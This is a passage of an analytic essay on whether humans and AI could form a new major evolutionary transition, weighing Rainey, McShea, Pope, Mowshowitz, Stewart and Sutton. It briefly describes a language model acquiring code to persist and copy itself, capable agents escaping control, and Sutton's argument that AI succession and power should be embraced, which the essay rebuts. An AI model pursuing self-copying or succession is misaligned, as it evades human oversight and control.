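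This second mapping also has a problem, because developers want capable AI agents, and capable parts are harder to control. Cells and insect workers became manageable partly by losing abilities. Control is still incomplete, because a body needs some cells that can divide, which, as McShea notes, leaves it vulnerable to cancer. A company that needs agents able to write software and launch other agents would take a comparable risk.

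Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human societies as an exception to the pattern. Institutions use reputation, punishment and pay to direct people towards shared goals, while people keep their general intelligence and move freely between groups. For highly capable agents, a society may be a better model than a body, but it is also a less reassuring one because people often evade institutions.

A real company could fit both mappings at once if its managers supervised AI agents while other AI systems assigned work to its employees. Whether the mitochondrion is a warning or a design to copy depends on who can overrule whom, which we can't learn from the biology.

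### Reproduction and freedom

Even if people were the parts, losing separate reproduction would not be the same as losing political or personal freedom. A person without children can be entirely free, and enslaved people have had children. In biology, "autonomy" means a unit's ability to live and reproduce by itself, not a person's right to speak, move or refuse an order.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, argues that human society may be undergoing a transition. Over 12,000 years, the largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations rose from between two and four to the 5,412 on one modern American list. Carmel thinks that people have been almost completely unable to live and reproduce apart from society since the first Mesopotamian cities, nearly 6,000 years ago. If he is right, the subjects of ancient kings and the citizens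 of modern democracies have been about equally inseparable from their societies, yet their freedoms differ enormously.

Carmel infers this dependence mainly from specialisation, because there are hardly any records of groups trying to leave. McShea thinks people can still physically survive alone in the wild, which, as far as anyone knows, none of their cells can do. The two claims are compatible, because a person might survive alone for years and still be unable to found a lasting community.

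McShea's fourth reason for doubting a human transition is that he sees little sign of simplification in people. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, and some researchers think humans have domesticated themselves, which might have eliminated some brain structures. McShea finds this inconclusive and knows of no formal data on the question. Some plant cells have lost nearly all their parts and rely on their neighbours for supplies, and human anatomy has certainly lost nothing comparable. Nejad Kourki adds that humans have nothing like a germline or a queen.

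In his earlier paper, McShea speculated that orderly societies might make individual lives simpler and less flexible. Alternatively, people might keep abilities they no longer need for survival and use them for art and science. Neither possibility has much evidence. People have not become simpler so far, but this mostly suggests that they have not gone through a transition, and it gives little indication of what one would do to them.

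Partnerships that never become transitions offer better grounds for hope. Rainey notes that the partners in a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, can keep some autonomy while their reproductive interests partly align. Legumes and the bacteria in their roots depend on each other in this looser way. People could likewise cooperate closely with AI without merging with it, particularly if they could still switch to another AI or do without one.

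People could, however, lose important freedoms long before any transition was complete. Rainey's inheritance rule would be compulsory from the start. He also considers institutions that would let people reproduce only together with particular AI systems. Such a rule would restrict people from the day it came into force, generations before selection among composites had much effect.

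## Whether the frame can predict or justify anything

Anyone forecasting the next major transition has only a few earlier ones to learn from. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight in 1995, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, allows that the right number may be seven. Biologists identified these events long after they happened, already knowing their consequences.

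The number of major transitions also depends on the definition. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein look for changes that altered what could evolve next, and propose five in nervous systems alone. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) lists fifteen: seven from biology, seven from human cultural history, and language. Someone who expects AI to be the next transition has to say which of these lists it would join.

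### A list, not a ladder

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human intelligence depended on one or two very improbable events, which later writers called "hard steps". Some of them used the major transitions as a list of such steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "category error". Many transitions, such as those that produced the colonies of naked mole-rats and of the Portuguese man o' war, had nothing to do with human origins. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen was necessary for human life but is not a major transition. People make a similar mistake when they put AI at the top of a series that climbs from cells through brains to machines.

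The dates also do not form a pattern that one could extend. The bacterium that became the chloroplast entered its host more than 1.03 billion years ago. Animals appeared more than 540 million years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in another photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and some biologists regard it as a chloroplast in the making.

*Paulinella* also suggests that the record is incomplete. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. Mills and colleagues think that if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as a separate case. The familiar transitions are those that left many descendants, and nobody knows how many others there were.

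Mills and colleagues also propose that the timing of key events in human ancestry depended on when the Earth's surface became fit for each new kind of organism. If so, the long gaps between those events are partly due to slow changes in the planet's environment, which don't affect how soon software could evolve.

### Thirty-five generations

Even without a timetable from the past, one can ask how long selection would need to act on people and their AI. Rainey describes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell in which selection acted on partnerships between two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in the fluorescent protein they made, red in one and green in the other. The researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and started two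 new communities from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each. In the control, they chose the 30 survivors at random.

After 35 rounds, or 70 days, green cells had taken over every control community because they grew faster. The selected line still had yellow communities, so selection among communities had overcome green cells' advantage within each one.

This supports Rainey's claim that outside rules can turn a pair of unlike partners into a unit of selection, but it does not show the partners becoming an individual. Rainey predicts that further selection would favour red and green cells that keep the mixture balanced by themselves, so the experimenters could stop choosing. Mathematical models support this prediction, but the experiment did not demonstrate it.

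Thirty-five human generations of 25 to 30 years would take 875 to 1,050 years. Developers who replaced their models every six months would do so 1,750 to 2,100 times in that period.

The experiment ran for thirty-five rounds, but these figures don't show how long a transition between humans and AI would take. That depends on how much the composites differ, how faithfully they pass on their differences, and how strongly those differences affect reproduction. The experimenters eliminated half of the communities in every round. Nothing nearly so severe happens to families because of the AI they use, so human selection would probably need more generations.

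The comparison does add to the problem of software updates that erase the differences between families. A model that a child receives at birth will be obsolete long before that child has children. Rainey could answer that the accumulated information matters more than the model. He counts that information as something a child could inherit, and a family's data might survive many changes of model, as a list of contacts survives a change of phone. But each new model would then have to use the old data in roughly the same way for the inherited differences to keep having the same effects.

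His claim that such transitions are "imminently realizable" is more plausible if it refers to the start of the process. A government could introduce the inheritance rule within a few years, but selection would then take many human lifetimes to produce a new individual, if it did so at all.

### Faster routes

AI systems might borrow useful variations instead of waiting for them to arise, as bacteria borrow genes for antibiotic resistance. Open Forum describes how a language model could work out what else it needs to persist and copy itself, then find suitable code on the internet. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that evolvable AI could inherit traits acquired during use and improve itself by design. Luc Steels, a co-author of the PNAS paper, calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

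This is a good answer to the speed objection when the evolving lineage consists only of software. It is a weak answer for Rainey's families, because a person and their AI reproduce as a pair only when the person has a child, however quickly the AI improves. Faster improvement could weaken the case for a transition, since less and less of a family's AI will come from the parents if it constantly borrows from elsewhere.

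Rainey suggests in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that firms could reproduce by copying their AI. This might avoid the delay, though he doesn't say how quickly firms could reproduce. If each firm founded new ones after one year, 35 generations would take 35 years, which is fast enough to matter to people alive today. But selection needs enough time for better firms to do better, and differences after a year of trading may be mostly luck. Selection would also act on firms' routines and choice of staff and hardly change human biology, a rather different outcome from the one Rainey imagined for parents and children.

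### When the past counts as evidence

The dispute about speed raises the more general question of how to tell when an event in evolution is evidence about AI. In 2023, two writers on AI risk argued about this question in relation to the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when AI's capabilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the idea often point to humans, whose abilities grew very slowly for millions of years and then very quickly.

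In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Culture let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning reached the next generation, culture would still advance around 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

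Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models instead of discarding billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its accidents unless they also use landmines.

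Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from history. He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had mostly pursued the survival of their genes, a leap in AI would surely seem less likely. If that history would have been evidence against a leap, the actual history must be some evidence for one.

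Pope's answer is easiest to follow in terms of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that some general tendency produces sudden leaps in both evolution and AI, and let *E* be the human leap. By Bayes' rule, *E* changes the odds on *H* by the factor

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

Supporters of the sharp left turn put the probability of the human leap near one if *H* is true and near zero if it is false, so the leap strongly favours *H*. Pope puts both probabilities near one, because culture would have produced the leap even without any general tendency. The ratio of the two is then about one, and the leap barely changes the odds of *H*.

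Mowshowitz's thought experiment correctly illustrates how evidence works, but it doesn't show how much human history should change our expectations about AI. If Pope were certain that culture explains the whole leap, the actual history would provide little evidence about AI, even though a history without a leap would have refuted his explanation. Nobody should be that certain, so the history probably provides some evidence. Mowshowitz also has a point about causes when he compares AI systems that help train better AI with people who teach other people. Pope agrees that this feedback could make progress very fast, but they disagree about how abrupt it would be.

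The same test applies to claims about transitions. Antibiotic resistance is decent evidence about AI variants that copy themselves with inherited differences under imperfect control, because the same process would be at work. The fate of the mitochondrion is much weaker evidence about what will happen to people. Its losses occurred inside cells that reproduced as wholes over an immense number of generations, and composites of humans and AI do not yet reproduce. Even when a forecast passes the test, the list of transitions contributes little to it, since a microbiologist who had never heard of major transitions could make the argument from resistance.

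For a similar reason, resemblance to earlier transitions is weak evidence. The PNAS paper points out that AI systems are growing in scale and complexity, and that teams of agents blur the boundary of a single system. Open Forum replies that these changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Such changes would be fairly likely whether or not a transition was under way.

### Trends and drives

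Some writers go further and claim that evolution has a direction and that AI lies along it. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry rejected the idea of a general drive towards complexity. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that they also thought the transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. The overview mentions an alternative view, that each transition is an accident but some transitions are bound to occur. That view would still leave open whether AI is one of them.

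The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case against mistaking a trend for a drive in his 1996 book *Full House*. Life began with organisms about as simple as living things can be. If every lineage since then had been equally likely to become slightly simpler or slightly more complex, lineages at the minimum could only have stayed there or become more complex. The complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to rise over time even though nothing favoured complexity, while most organisms would stay near the minimum, as bacteria have. To find a real drive, one would have to show that lineages well above the minimum gain complexity more often than they lose it.

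John Stewart, who writes on evolutionary theory, thinks evolution has a drive towards progress. In his essay "The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe" (in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, edited by Clément Vidal, 2009), he argues that evolution has organised living things into cooperative groups of increasing scale and has made them better at discovering new adaptations. He says biologists resisted this idea partly because the founders of modern evolutionary theory wanted their field to look respectable and kept talk of progress out of it.

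Even if that history is correct, it does not show that evolution has a direction, but Stewart also offers a mechanism. Cooperation usually fails because cheats take the benefits without contributing. A "manager", such as the DNA in a body's cells or the government of a society, can suppress cheats, reward contributors and keep part of the gain. Selection then favours managers that organise cooperation well. Large cooperative groups control more resources and can cope with more kinds of challenge, so Stewart expects their advantage to recur in many environments.

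Stewart does more than point to a trend, and he doesn't assume that evolution is drawn toward a future goal. But he accepts that selection favours larger scale only when the benefits exceed the costs, and that the process can stall or reverse. How often the benefits exceed the costs is an empirical question. He also says that a growing share of living processes has come under larger organisations. Measuring that share would be a better test than measuring the largest living organisation, because Gould's random process would also increase the maximum size.

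### From where evolution leads to what people should do

Stewart expects the next step to be a cooperative global society, with AI making it more adaptable. By his own account, natural selection would not continue the trend beyond that point, because a global society has no immediate rivals. Evolution will advance further only if people decide to advance it. He urges them to do so, even though the destination is uncertain and their own desires will often conflict with it.

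Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He called this a "major transition" from replicators to an age of design. In his view, people can make children without understanding how intelligence works, but they can understand and deliberately change an AI, and AIs may go on to design other AIs. He thinks "we should be proud" of bringing this about.

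Sutton's age of design is not a major transition in the biologists' strict sense. He suggests that future AIs may not replicate at all, in which case they would not form a Darwinian population. This is almost the reverse of the ecosystem scenario that worries Müller and his co-authors, although both use the same phrase.

The abstract of Sutton's February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, puts the step from fact to value in one sentence. It presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". Written out in full, the argument needs three lines:

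1. The universe, or evolution, is heading towards AI.
2. People should embrace whatever the universe or evolution is heading towards.
3. So people should embrace AI.

The second line is missing from the abstract, and it is hard to believe as a general rule. Bacteria exposed to antibiotics predictably evolve resistance, and no one concludes that doctors should help them. Inevitability doesn't support the premise either. Something that will happen whatever people do needs no help. If people can still affect when it happens or how well it goes, they need a reason to prefer one outcome to another, and the direction of evolution is not such a reason.

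Sutton also said in the interview that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and he warned against feeling entitled to a good future because humans were here first. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that one would want to know which kind was coming. That seems right. The warning about entitlement has some force against people who value human control purely for its own sake, but people can object to harm without claiming any privilege for having arrived first. Sutton also wants change to be voluntary, a value he did not get from cosmic history.

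Stewart is more careful about the missing premise. He denies deriving values from facts alone. He starts from a wish for life to flourish and for one's own life to have meaning, which he expects intelligent beings to share, and adds that only a contribution to some larger process could have effects that last indefinitely. This makes the argument logically respectable, but it now depends on the idea that an action is futile unless its effects last forever. Most people reject that idea whenever they comfort someone who is ill. A wish for life to flourish could just as well lead someone to protect humanity from a risky merger.

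Those who warn against a transition also need a premise about values. Müller and his co-authors assume that the collapse of human society would be terrible, which is easy to accept. In heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Hochberg says a merger is not "necessarily threatening" and notes that past transitions brought more complex and stable forms of organisation. His reassurance is less complete, because complexity and stability are properties of the whole, and someone who might become a part would also want to know how the parts fare.

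### Hypotheses and checks

The best case for the frame is the more modest one that it gives researchers hypotheses about AI and mechanisms to look for. Müller and colleagues use it partly in this way. They say claims about the timescale of the threat call for "restrained confidence", but they compare the situation with the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew the routes by which animal viruses could reach people. Governments could have restricted those routes without knowing which virus would come or when. If self-copying with inherited variation is a route to uncontrolled evolution, governments can likewise restrict it without a forecast.

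For this to work, regulators have to recognise the route. Rana and Singh therefore want ordinary AI risk management to include an "evolvability risk assessment", with checks like those on their list, that goes beyond asking whether a model is capable, biased or deceptive. An assessor might well find nothing, and that possibility is an advantage over talk of an inevitable next step, which no finding could count against.

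In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) likewise make only conditional claims about a merger between humans and AI. If AI acquired real agency and evolved autonomously, its coevolution with people could become a major transition. A stable individual would still require mechanisms that align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict, and they see no guarantee that these would develop. They also distinguish close partnerships in which the person can monitor and correct the AI from those in which that control has broken down, for example when a lonely user grows attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees. Such a pair may be very tightly coupled, but in a way that amplifies errors and delusions. Closeness is therefore a poor measure of progress towards a well-functioning whole. Psychologists can study the difference between these two kinds of partnership now, without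 waiting for any evolution.

Rainey's idea about firms can also be tested. He argues that a transition could go unnoticed because AI first appears as just a tool, and the frame gives researchers a reason to check whether new organisations inherit anything through it. They could compare branches that start with a copy of the parent firm's AI with branches that start without one, and measure which resemble the parent more closely after several years. If the copied AI made no lasting difference, the case for a transition through firms would lose much of its support.
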